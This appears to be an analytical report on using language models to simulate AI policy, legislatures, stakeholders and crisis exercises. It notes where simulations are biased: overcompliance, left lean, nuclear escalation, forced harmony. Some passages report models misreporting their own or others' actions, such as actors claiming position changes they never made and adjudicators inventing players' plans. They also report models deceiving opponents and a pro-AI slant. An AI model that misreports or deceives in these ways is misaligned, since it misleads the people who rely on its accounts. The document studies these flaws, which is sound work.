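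People also choose from the options they are given, and lobbyists work hard to get their preferred options onto the list. Without human players in the same situation for comparison, we can't tell whether 40.5% is too high. The experiment also used only one model, and only proposals that the simulated stakeholders had already accepted once, so the percentages may not apply to other proposals. Still, if a prompt tells simulated companies that they may "comply, lobby or relocate", that list partly determines how many relocate.

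Direct instructions can have an even larger effect. In a simulation of the 2022 US controls on chip exports, the actors played by DeepSeek-V3 formed 77 coalitions, and none linked an American actor with a Chinese one. When Le and colleagues asked the actors to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions included one. An official who saw only the second run might conclude that export controls bring the two countries' industries together.

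Background explanations in a prompt can also act as instructions. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates elections in which voters choose a candidate, then vote again after seeing a poll. In some voting systems the prompt explains wasted votes and identifies the likely winners, but under proportional representation it doesn't identify any. Onami and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of voting systems therefore reflects the effects of this guidance as well as the poll.

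Simulated actors may describe changes that have not happened, so reading the transcript closely doesn't solve the problem. In a ten-round discussion of the chip controls, actors played by Qwen2.5-72B reported 13 changes of position, but none had changed its recorded position. Twelve of the 13 reports only repeated that the controls should expand. Simulations can also get the relationships between actors wrong. In a simulation of a US government programme that gives researchers access to computing power, NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other. The real companies both took part in the programme, but they contributed separately.

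### Do simulated laws pass too often?

A simulation that uses a polite, helpful model might be too optimistic about regulation. It could overstate how often laws pass, how well they work, or how much the people they affect welcome them. It could make any of these errors without the others.

The best evidence on whether models can predict if a law will pass comes from general European legislation. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had models play 710 members of the parliament in 47 important votes from 2024. Each prompt described the member and included speeches about the proposal, with the speakers' names and parties removed. The actual votes were 77% in favour, 17% against and 6% abstentions. The best model predicted individual votes clearly better than always predicting a vote in favour, but consistently predicted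 too many votes in favour and almost no abstentions.

Kreutner and colleagues also asked the models to vote as a "helpful assistant" instead of playing a person. The two largest models supported 43 of the 47 proposals, and a smaller one supported 46.

Much of this slant seems to come from the material in the prompt. About two thirds of the speeches supported the proposals. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite, the excess of yes votes among the simulated members gave way to a slight excess of no votes. Without a role to play, one of the two largest models went from 43 yes votes to 32, but the other did not change its votes, so the wording can't explain everything. Kreutner and colleagues had used speeches because official summaries and press releases tend to describe only a proposal's benefits. A ministry that pastes its own summary of the licensing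 law into the prompt would make the mistake they were trying to avoid.

For AI laws, the claim that simulated bills pass too often is still a conjecture. Le and colleagues report balanced accuracy for their 99 bills, which doesn't show whether the models' errors were mostly false passes or false failures. Most bills in Congress never reach a vote, so a simulator that models only votes could predict every one correctly and still pass far too many laws. The European test covered only proposals that reached a vote. PoliticalSim includes a committee whose chair can end a bill, which is closer to how legislatures work.

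### Do simulated laws work too well?

Some research on this topic deals directly with AI policy. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write short stories, set in 2029, about harm from AI in the American news media. They then gave it the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to label AI-generated content, and asked it to rewrite each story as if that law were in force. Then 234 people rated both versions.

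The average severity of the harm fell from 3.66 to 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5. The law seemed to help most with copyright, readers' control over what they see, and jobs. It made no significant difference to education, security or social cohesion. The harm in stories about exhaustion with the news tended to get slightly worse, perhaps because labels give people one more thing to read. A model that assumed laws work would probably have produced a more uniform improvement.

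But some of the stories are very generous to the law. In one, an AI system invents a scandal that forces a politician out of an election. In the rewritten version, the false article carries a label and the readers all pay attention to a fact-check. The law requires the label but does not make people read a fact-check. In another, less reassuring story, a journalist trusts labelled articles more because she assumes a person has reviewed them, but the articles are still wrong.

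Nobody can compare these ratings with real harm in 2029, so the study can't show whether a fall of 0.38 points is too large. It also lacks a control in which GPT-4 rewrites the same stories under an irrelevant law, which would have shown how much, if at all, rewriting alone lowers severity.

A follow-up study by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, gives more reason for suspicion. It searched through combinations of measures that members of the public had suggested against political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news. A model rewrote the stories for each combination, and another model, tuned to match human ratings, scored the results. When the search optimized only for harm reduction, it selected 11 measures on average, and severity fell by 1.76 points. When it weighted harm, cost and public preference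 equally, it usually selected a single measure, and severity still fell by 1.28 points, almost three quarters as much. Keeping the best-scoring combinations inflates both numbers, but it is hard to believe that one rule, such as openness about data collection, would do so much against political manipulation.

In the runs that ignored cost, 67% of the chosen combinations included at least one measure that the researchers had judged legally or technically impossible. One such measure would have made it illegal to use AI to misrepresent facts. A large combination would often include an impossible measure by chance, so this doesn't prove that the model is biased toward them, but it does show that neither the stories nor the ratings reliably screened them out. A story can simply assume that a law is perfectly enforced, while a real regulator needs staff, evidence and a legal power that survives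 in court.

Barnett and colleagues stress that their method measures perceived harm, and recommend that experts remove impossible policy measures before the simulation. They add that even if the rating model is too generous to rewritten stories in general, the ranking of the measures can still be right. This seems a sensible way to use the method. The ministry could use it to decide which parts of the licensing law need closer study, but shouldn't quote the fall in severity as a benefit of the law.

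### Do stakeholders welcome regulation too much?

The evidence on this is mixed. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a game with three actors. A user decides whether to trust an AI product, a developer decides whether to follow safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them.

In the game, the developer earns 4 points if the user trusts the product. It loses 0.5 points if it follows the rules, and is fined 1.5 points if it breaks them and the regulator enforces them. A trusted developer therefore gets 3.5 points for complying under either regulator, while breaking the rules earns it 2.5 under a strict regulator and 4 under a lenient one. The regulator loses either 0.5 or 5 points by enforcing the rules, depending on the version of the game, so without a reward for catching offenders it does better by being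 lenient.

When users could not see the regulator's reputation, game theory usually predicted that users would trust, developers would break the rules and regulators would let them. Users played by GPT-4o mostly refused to trust, and its regulators enforced the rules more often than predicted. When users could base their trust on the regulator's record, GPT-4o's players became more trusting and compliant, while Mistral Large's became less so. But over ten rounds, cooperation by GPT-4o's developers and regulators declined, while Mistral Large's fell at first and then recovered.

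Buscemi and colleagues describe the models overall as more pessimistic than the theory, so at least these two models do not always trust regulation. But the study compared the models with a theory rather than with human players, and it measured trust in a product, which is different from welcoming a law.

PolicyCast's training data show hints of optimism. Of the examples that Le and colleagues collected automatically, largely with a language model, 95% recorded a benefit to the affected party, compared with 81% of the test cases that a person had researched. The two sets cover different policies and years, so the gap is not a precise measure of slant. Even so, a company simulator trained only on the automatic examples would learn to predict that AI policies almost always benefit the affected party.

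High simulated support among the public may be accurate. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey that includes China, Germany, the UK and the US, found broad support for regulating AI. Even the less popular forms of regulation scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and people in every country preferred safety to innovation. If the ministry's simulated voters like the licensing law, officials need a real poll before concluding that the simulation is biased. None of these studies compares simulated companies' reactions to an AI law with what real companies have said, so the claim that models make stakeholders too welcoming remains a conjecture.

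### Political leanings

Post-trained language models tend to lean left on political questionnaires. Rozado found this in 2024 when he gave eleven political tests to 24 conversational models. Models without post-training did not answer consistently enough to show a leaning.

A model's own leaning can affect a simulation even when the program assigns it other people's views. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes simulated US presidential elections in which the voters' profiles contained varying amounts of model-written detail. As the detail increased, the voters moved left, until every state voted for the Democratic candidate. The same shift occurred in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results were probably in the training data. It also occurred when one model answered for voters that another had invented.

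In the European Parliament study, the best model predicted the votes of centrist and centre-left groups most accurately and those of groups at either end of the spectrum least accurately. Simulated members of the groups at either end were also much more likely to change their votes when the speeches argued the opposite case. The ministry would therefore get the least reliable simulations of the members most likely to fight a new law.

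*Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people's political ideology did not shape their support for regulating AI. If that holds, a model's left-leaning bias should not by itself change simulated voters' support for a licensing law. But a model may link ideology to support for regulation more closely than people do, and legislators may divide on the issue even if voters don't. Nobody has tested either possibility directly.

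Other slants in policy simulations do not fit on a left–right scale. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas and 72 smaller categories. They ran each combination of model and country six times and compared the 48 budgets with typical European spending. The last column below shows each area's share if a model gave all 72 categories the same amount.

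| Area | Real share | Models' average | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 40–45% | 14–15% | 7% |
| Health | 25–30% | 19% | 15% |
| Family | 8–10% | 6% | 8% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11% | 10% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8–9% | 10% |

A left-wing bias alone would probably not lead models to cut pensions by two thirds. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, in which the housing crisis and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions. A simulated parliament debating AI policy might similarly spend its time on deepfakes and job losses, which people argue about constantly, and ignore the budget for inspectors.

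However, the design of the task may explain part of the result. The models' averages for employment and housing are close to an equal split, so the models may have been spreading money evenly across the list. The prompt also mentioned housing and youth unemployment among Spain's problems. The real shares come from statistics in which pensions, health and a few other benefits make up nearly all social spending, while the models had to fund education, justice and the environment out of the same 100%. Changing the number of housing categories would show how much of the slant comes from the list, as Le and colleagues' replay did for proposed actions.

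*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested how well models reproduce the official reasons for bills in the Romanian Senate. The leading models reproduced them closely, averaging more than 4.6 out of 5. All the models coped with proposals that followed a standard pattern but struggled with politically unusual ones, for which they produced plausible reasons that had no basis in the record. The study concludes that a fixed political leaning is not the main danger for lawmakers who use these models.

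## Running a crisis exercise with language models

Once the licensing law is in force, the ministry may have to apply it in an emergency, such as when a company has trained a powerful AI system without a licence and someone has stolen a copy. Officials could rehearse their response in an exercise where people or models play the ministry, the company and a foreign government over several rounds. Most evidence on how models behave in such exercises comes from military games. It looks contradictory because models that play rival leaders tend to escalate, while models that talk in a group tend to agree too easily.

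### A turn, step by step

In Snow Globe, Hogan and Brennen's program, the organiser supplies a scenario or has a model write one from a short prompt. The players then state their plans without seeing each other's plans for that turn, and the adjudicator uses them to write a story from which the next turn starts. The organiser chooses how much time each turn covers.

Hogan and Brennen's exercise on an AI accident is a simpler version. It uses HAIWIRE, a tabletop game in which players draw an AI incident at random and then a series of complications. In the published example, a company's chess-playing robot has broken its seven-year-old opponent's finger. One model plays the company's entire management. It apologises to the family, offers to support the child's treatment, investigates the robot, and promises a recall if it finds a fault. In the next card, employees are furious because most of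 them learned of the accident online or from outsiders. Management responds with open forums, regular press releases and more training. The model finishes a full game in less than a minute, while a small group of people may need twenty minutes or more.

This version has no adjudicator, because HAIWIRE's designers wrote the complications in advance. The employees are furious whatever management did on the previous turn. That is useful for training, but it doesn't show how often a company that handled an accident this way would face a staff revolt.

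The model's answers also seem too good to be realistic. Management never denies fault, blames the child or worries about the cost of a recall. One model writes everyone's responses, so no lawyer tells the others to keep quiet. Hogan and Brennen call the response well-rounded, which is fair if the aim is to list things to consider. To predict a company's behaviour, researchers would have to compare the answers with what real companies did, or with the answers of people playing the same cards.

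### Where a model can add drama

Games with rival players need an adjudicator, and a model in that role has more room to push events in one direction. Hogan and Brennen found that models readily invent developments that no player ordered if the prompt contains the sentence "Include unexpected consequences." The instruction is reasonable, since real crises have such developments. In their example, the leaders of two invented countries both have orders to avoid war at all costs and respond to a dispute over a province with diplomacy and economic offers. But in the adjudicator's account of the next month, several of the province's leaders change sides and complicate the talks, other countries threaten sanctions, and ethnic tensions flare up elsewhere in both countries.

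All these surprises make matters worse, although a sudden compromise would have been just as unexpected. One game isn't enough to show a bias towards escalation, but an organiser could run the same turn fifty times, label each surprise as calming, neutral or inflaming, and compare the proportions with those for a human adjudicator's surprises.

The adjudicator can also misreport what the players did. Hogan and Brennen list making up players' plans among its most common faults. Suppose the ministry's simulated company offers to hand over its security records, and the adjudicator writes that it refused. The player running the ministry might then order a raid, and the transcript would show a conflict that neither player started. Snow Globe lets a person take any role, so an official could act as adjudicator, or at least check each account against the players' plans before the next turn.

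### Nuclear-crisis games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had eight copies of the same model play eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model summarised the consequences. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some form of escalation, and most did so even in a neutral scenario that began without a conflict. The nations tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But no people played the game for comparison, and some of the nations had profiles that gave them the goal of changing the world order.

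Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested models that were current in early 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both leaders moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their numerical values.

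In 95% of the games, at least one side escalated at least as far as a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a limited strike on a military target. The table shows how often each model reached a given level, as a share of its 14 appearances. A game between two copies of the same model counts as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
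|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Two of the rungs above the tactical strike are threats, so the first column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. The last column includes accidents as well as deliberate choices. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but twice picked a slightly lower rung, which the game's rule for random accidents raised to the top.

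The ladder also included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, but no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical rung in 17% of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that rung every time and won six of eight. The average aggressiveness of the other two models hardly changed. But the deadline games also had different stories, including one about a coming nuclear attack and another about the overthrow of the government, so the deadline may not explain the whole change, as Payne acknowledges.

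### Do the rules reward escalation?

A sceptic could reply that Payne's models escalated because the game rewarded them for it. After each turn, the side with the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game. A more aggressive action therefore usually gained more territory or lost less, whatever the opponent did. Escalation also reduced both sides' military forces, but territory decided the winner.

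Conceding, by contrast, had almost no possible benefit under these rules, because any gain for one side was a loss for the other. In a real crisis, a leader may give up something minor in return for something more important, and both sides can end up better off.

Other rules also encouraged escalation. A threat of strategic attack earned its full value in territory only after one side had reached the tactical rung, which made reaching that rung more attractive. Accidents occurred in 86% of games and could only make an action more aggressive. The scenarios were also extreme. In the one where Gemini chose all-out war, both leaders read in their briefing that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so launching was the logical choice for a player who believed it.

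Payne responds to a related criticism, that the Cold War setting steered the models, by pointing out that different models behaved very differently under identical conditions. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling that it might use nuclear weapons, so the rules didn't force the models to escalate. But differences between models can't show whether any of them is more aggressive than a person would be in the same position.

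The ministry could easily build a similar reward into its own exercise. If the winner is whoever controls the stolen AI system at the end, a raid will look better than a negotiated return, even if the raid damages later cooperation with the industry.

### What a human control group can settle

When people and models play the same game, they face the same extreme scenario and menu of actions, so those features alone can't explain a difference between them. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues made this comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) with 107 national security experts in 21 teams. The teams advised a US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. They first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then decided how to respond after the weapon had killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game, with a single model writing a whole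 team's discussion and then choosing the team's actions.

Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts, and GPT-4 chose 8 about as often. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate on the first move, but showed no clear pattern on the second. They also differed from each other, with GPT-3.5 choosing to fire at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4.

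The agreement on 13 actions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "about as often" means that Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. If half of the 21 human teams choose an action, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 21), or 21 percentage points. A comparison of these teams with 80 simulated games could easily miss a true gap of 20 points.

A briefing that tells a model to avoid escalation can have the opposite effect. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. Adding these instructions to the prompt made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, perhaps because the model gave most weight to protecting American lives. Similarly, if the ministry tells its simulated regulator to protect the public and avoid a confrontation with the industry, the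 regulator might become more confrontational.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four exercises. Three concerned international tensions and the fourth a wildfire in the United States. Students and models chose economic, security and political actions from menus of three to six options. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to 16–33%, about what random choice from such menus would produce.

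The models may have done badly in round two because they didn't know what had happened in round one. In the published prompt, the model has to give every country's decisions for both rounds at once, while the students heard and discussed the results of round one before choosing again. This explanation is simpler than the one Solopova and colleagues suggest, which is that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex.

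Every model chose more severe actions between rounds, and so did the students, who ended up in the middle of the range. This weakens the claim that escalation is unique to language models. An official who saw only the models' results would probably mistake the increase for a bias specific to the models.

Even a large control group leaves part of the error unknown. The total error of a simulation is the sum of two differences:

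model − reality = (model − human players) + (human players − reality)

Suppose that models order the company to shut down its computers in 70% of games, and officials playing the same game do so in 50%. The first difference, between models and human players, is +20 points. If ministers would give that order in only 20% of real emergencies of this kind, the second difference, between human players and real ministers, is +30 points, and the simulation is off by 50 points. A human control group measures only the first difference. The second depends on who plays, since students may take risks that a minister would not, and on how seriously the players take a crisis they know is invented.

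People and models may also respond differently to the game's artificial features. An expert told that hesitation means total annihilation may see this as a way to speed up the game and discount it, while a model may take it literally. The extreme scenario would then cause the gap between the two groups, even though both received it. Running a milder version with both groups would show whether the gap shrinks.

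### AI races played by people

The most relevant human games for AI crises come from Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to build very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. On each turn, a team could take up to two policy actions that it made up itself and divide its research effort between areas of AI. Teams could keep these decisions secret, and a facilitator decided the results.

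Human players also escalated in the games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Companies generally raced each other, spying and cyberattacks were widespread, and the losing side of a race often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when governments imposed it, and even then deception was common. An AI-race simulation that ends in sabotage is therefore not necessarily biased, at least compared with human play.

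But these games can't supply a rate of escalation for comparison. The three facilitators who reported the patterns had also designed the game and decided the outcomes. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Such players know the arguments about AI races well and may act them out.

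The games are more useful for identifying specific behaviour to look for. Human players who ran companies tended to emphasise safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Government policy was slow and mostly reactive, and American elections disrupted long-term plans. If the ministry's simulated companies never say one thing and do another, or its simulated governments respond promptly and sensibly to everything, the exercise is missing behaviour that human players showed repeatedly.

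### Groups that agree too easily

Lamparth and colleagues found that, in the discussions models wrote for simulated teams, members made short statements, rarely disagreed, and hardly responded to each other except to agree. This "farcical harmony" persisted when the prompt stressed that players must discuss the options to reach an agreement. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results.

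In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families simulate ordinary chatroom conversations in which each participant had a social role. They then compared the results with two large collections of chats between pairs of online workers. The simulated conversations were more positive and contained less disagreement. Successive messages were also more alike in meaning, and topics introduced in the first few messages dominated the rest of the chat. In the paper's example, someone mentions a park, and everyone else keeps talking about what to do there.

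At a simulated hearing on the licensing law, the first speaker might determine what everyone else discusses. If a chip company opens by talking about jobs, the child-safety group and the university may talk about jobs as well. The ministry can check this by running the hearing several times, with a different speaker going first each time.

In the one small model that Bian and colleagues tested with up to 32 participants, the tone became more positive once a group had more than about five members, and the participants' messages became more alike. So adding thirty simulated stakeholders to the hearing could strengthen the apparent consensus without adding any new opinions.

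The models also generated an unrepresentative set of people. The table compares their roles with the world's workforce and with how often books mention each kind of occupation. Bian and colleagues used the book mentions as a rough guide to the models' training text.

| Occupations | World's workforce | Roles generated by the models | Mentions of occupations in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, such as teachers and engineers | 10.4% | 26.6–62.2% | 52.2% |
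| Managers | 3.5% | Up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 0.7–6.4% | 1.7% |

The generated roles resemble the books much more than the workforce. This fits the idea that models learn which roles to generate from the kinds of people others write about, although a correlation can't prove it. The world's workforce is also a harsh standard for an exercise set in a rich country, which has more professionals and far fewer farm workers. A ministry can largely avoid the problem by choosing the participants itself instead of asking a model to suggest "typical citizens".

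To explain the tone, Bian and colleagues looked at two datasets of rated answers, of the kind developers use in post-training. The preferred answers were more positive than the rejected ones and closer in meaning to the prompt. A model trained on such ratings could learn to write cheerfully and stay on topic. This evidence is again only correlational, because nobody trained the same model with and without these ratings and compared the resulting chats.

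The effect was weaker in the two models designed to reason before answering, GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. GPT-o3's tone didn't differ significantly from that of one of the two human collections. Many newer models also reason before they answer, so they might show less harmony.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to political arguments. The simulated participants had no goals and nothing to lose, so they had little reason to quarrel. Giving them opposing interests might make them disagree more. On the other hand, the human chats were friendly conversations between strangers. Real people arguing about a law that could close their company would presumably be less polite, so the gap between simulated and real debate might be larger than the one Bian and colleagues measured.

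### Adversaries that are too reasonable

A crisis exercise often needs someone to play a hostile or dishonest actor. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen military representatives from twelve NATO countries. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norwegian waters. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports how the players and four experts on Russia judged the model's performance.

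The simulated Russia was a capable opponent in some ways. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, it sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the United Nations, stopped exports of Arctic oil, and staged video footage that made the inspection look like an attack. This divided the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the argument in public. But the experts found its behaviour too logical and measured. At one point it proposed an environmental conference, and it never made a nuclear threat, took a disproportionate step, or engaged in the brinkmanship they expected of the Kremlin.

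The prompt gave the model little reason to behave otherwise. It included a penalty for escalation and assigned weights to Russian institutions, but it didn't describe Vladimir Putin's personality or attitude to risk. Wolfe names both the penalty and the models' training as likely causes, but the exercise can't separate their effects. It also had no human team playing Russia for comparison, so the finding that the model was "too measured" rests on expert judgement alone.

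The simulated state was also implausibly efficient. Every turn, it took a coordinated set of military, diplomatic and economic measures, while real governments suffer from delays, shortages and bad information. The model also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. Similarly, in an exercise about AI policy, a regulator might seize a company's computers overnight under a power that the law doesn't give it.

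Payne's games show that models can play dishonestly. Gemini's action matched its public signal only half the time. Claude's actions mostly matched its signals at low levels of conflict, but when it escalated to the nuclear level, it did more than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. His game made deception easy by asking for a public signal and a private action on every turn, and it described one leader as cunning and unpredictable. The ministry could borrow this design by asking its simulated company both what it tells the regulator about the theft and what it does internally. If the prompt asks only for a response, the company may well announce its complete plan, as the managers of the chess robot did.

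### Why models both escalate and agree

Differences between models can't explain the contradiction, because it also appears within a single experiment. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the models wrote discussions in which everyone agreed, yet they were readier than the experts to escalate on the first move. Agreement might even contribute to escalation. Someone on a real team may object to firing on a ship and restrain the others, but a simulated team with no dissenters lacks that restraint. Nobody has tested this, but an organiser could do so by assigning one player to argue against every plan.

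The studies also differed in what they measured, since those that found escalation looked mainly at actions, while Bian and colleagues looked at language. A model's language can stay restrained while its actions escalate. In Solopova and colleagues' exercises, every model's stated reasons were mainly about stability and avoiding escalation, while the choices became more severe from one round to the next. That category of reasons also includes deterrence, so it isn't purely peaceful. In Payne's game, GPT-5.2 described several nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". An official who judged the ministry's exercise by its tone could miss a serious escalation.

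Four features of an exercise might push models one way or the other.

A player's stated goal seems to matter a great deal. In Hogan and Brennen's crisis, armed conflict was rare when both leaders put peace first and common when neither did. When only one did, it broke out in 4 of 20 runs. A player's described personality may matter less, since calling players pacifists had no clear effect in Lamparth and colleagues' game. But that game used different models and a different format, so varying goals and personalities separately in one exercise would be a better test.

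**The menu and the scoring.** Naming an option can make a simulated actor much more likely to choose it, as the replay of coalition proposals showed. But no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on Payne's menu, so listing peaceful options isn't enough when the rules make them losing moves. Earlier war games also suggest that game design contributes to escalation. Lamparth and colleagues note that nuclear use went up when the American military first replaced human players with computer models, decades before ChatGPT. Those programs had no post-training and were not trained on internet text, so neither can explain the increase.

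A scenario's genre may affect how models act in it. A nuclear standoff resembles the strategy books and thrillers in which leaders threaten each other, while a chatroom resembles small talk. Models agreed with students most in the wildfire exercise, where the actors had a common problem, and least in the exercise about rivalry in the Arctic. Genre can't explain everything, since most of the models Rivera and colleagues tested escalated even without any initial conflict. But that scenario still gave nations with competing aims a list of military actions to choose from.

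Post-training is a plausible source of the pleasant tone. Payne suspects that it also explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline, though he can't prove this without access to OpenAI's training. It doesn't prevent escalation, which occurred in his games even though all the models had been post-trained. Post-training may affect how a model describes its actions more than which actions it takes.

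Models seem to follow the cues of the situation too closely, which would explain most of these results. They chat pleasantly when nothing is at stake, escalate when the game provides an escalation ladder, and stay below the threshold of war when the prompt penalises escalation. People respond to such cues too, but they also bring habits, fears and grudges that the organiser didn't write into the scenario. This explanation is still a guess. If it is right, changing only the scoring rule in Payne's game, so that both sides lose points for destruction, would sharply reduce nuclear use and affect models more than human players.

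### How much applies to AI policy

The first move in Lamparth and colleagues' game is the closest thing to a direct test, because players had to decide how to control an AI system. Compared with the experts, GPT-3.5 more often allowed the AI weapon to fire automatically, and GPT-4 more often allowed it to select targets but not to fire. The weapon's stated accuracy significantly affected both models' decisions. The experts' decisions only tended in the same direction, which could have been chance. If this carried over to civilian policy, simulated officials might trust a technical claim about an AI system more than real officials would. But the result comes from two old models in a military crisis, and newer models may behave differently.

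The evidence on the rest is indirect. The chess-robot exercise concerns an AI accident but is a single demonstration with one player and no human comparison. Intelligence Rising covers AI races but uses human players. None of the studies compares models with people in an exercise about a licensing dispute, a stolen AI system or a regulator's emergency order.

Some findings should transfer to AI policy exercises better than others. The tendency to agree appeared in both casual chats and military discussions, so it would probably also appear in a simulated meeting between a ministry and AI companies. But we can't use the frequency of nuclear strikes in Payne's games to estimate the frequency of lawsuits or raids, because a dispute between a regulator and a company has courts, appeals and settlements, and both sides expect to deal with each other again.

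Which way the ministry's exercise is biased may therefore depend on how officials design it. A round-table format could make the company and the regulator settle too quickly, while a contest for control of the stolen system could make them fight too hard. If officials run the same crisis in both formats before paying for human players, they can see how much the format affects the outcome.

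## How simulations portray AI itself

The way a model portrays AI can bias even a well-designed simulation. Every voter, company and regulator in the ministry's simulation is reacting to AI, so if the model makes AI look more dangerous or more useful than people believe it is, all their reactions could shift together.

Simulations could be biased either against AI or in its favor. The novels, films and research papers in the training text contain many AI systems that lie, escape or turn on their makers, so a model that has learned from them might simulate a dangerous machine and a frightened public. But the same text also includes years of enthusiastic writing about AI products, investments and careers, and post-training by AI companies could add to that enthusiasm. The model might then simulate a public that trusts AI more than real people do.

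### What real people think of AI

Americans are more negative than positive about AI. For Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 5,119 US adults answered questions about AI in February 2026. Only 16% expected its effect on society over the next 20 years to be positive, while 40% expected a negative effect, 31% expected equal amounts of both and 13% were not sure. They were slightly less negative about the effect on their own lives, with 23% expecting it to be positive and 31% negative. 63% chose "too quickly" to describe the speed of progress, and 2% chose "too slowly".

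A model could easily get some details of public opinion about AI wrong. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that adults under 30 are more negative about AI than older adults, although they use it more. The party difference in confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively has also reversed, presumably because the presidency changed hands. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%. A model whose training text ends in 2024 would probably still portray Republicans as the less confident party.

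Attitudes to AI also depend on the country and the question. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots, and 70% that they felt worried about the risks. On a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), they averaged 56.7. A silicon sample of British voters could therefore be too pessimistic if it resembled Pew's American respondents. It could also be wrong if it treated enthusiasts and worriers as separate groups, since many people are both.

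### Signs of a slant in AI's favour

An early study found that language models were much more positive than people about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Around New Year 2024, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa asked seven models 39 questions about AGI for *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues* (2025). On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most positive, the models averaged 3.77 and three groups of people averaged 2.97. GPT-4 scored highest, at 4.12.

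This is weak evidence about today's simulations. The models are long out of date, and the 337 people came mostly from Serbia and were recruited through two university networks and a community of futurists. The models also answered as themselves, not as simulated people. A model that gives positive answers about AI when asked directly might still give negative ones when prompted to reply as a worried nurse.

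*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Trabelsi and colleagues first asked the models for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or startup ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of startups and fields of study, but in only 41% of the investment lists. They call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI deserves to be on such a list. The prompts also asked for the current "top" or "most promising" options, which invites fashionable answers.

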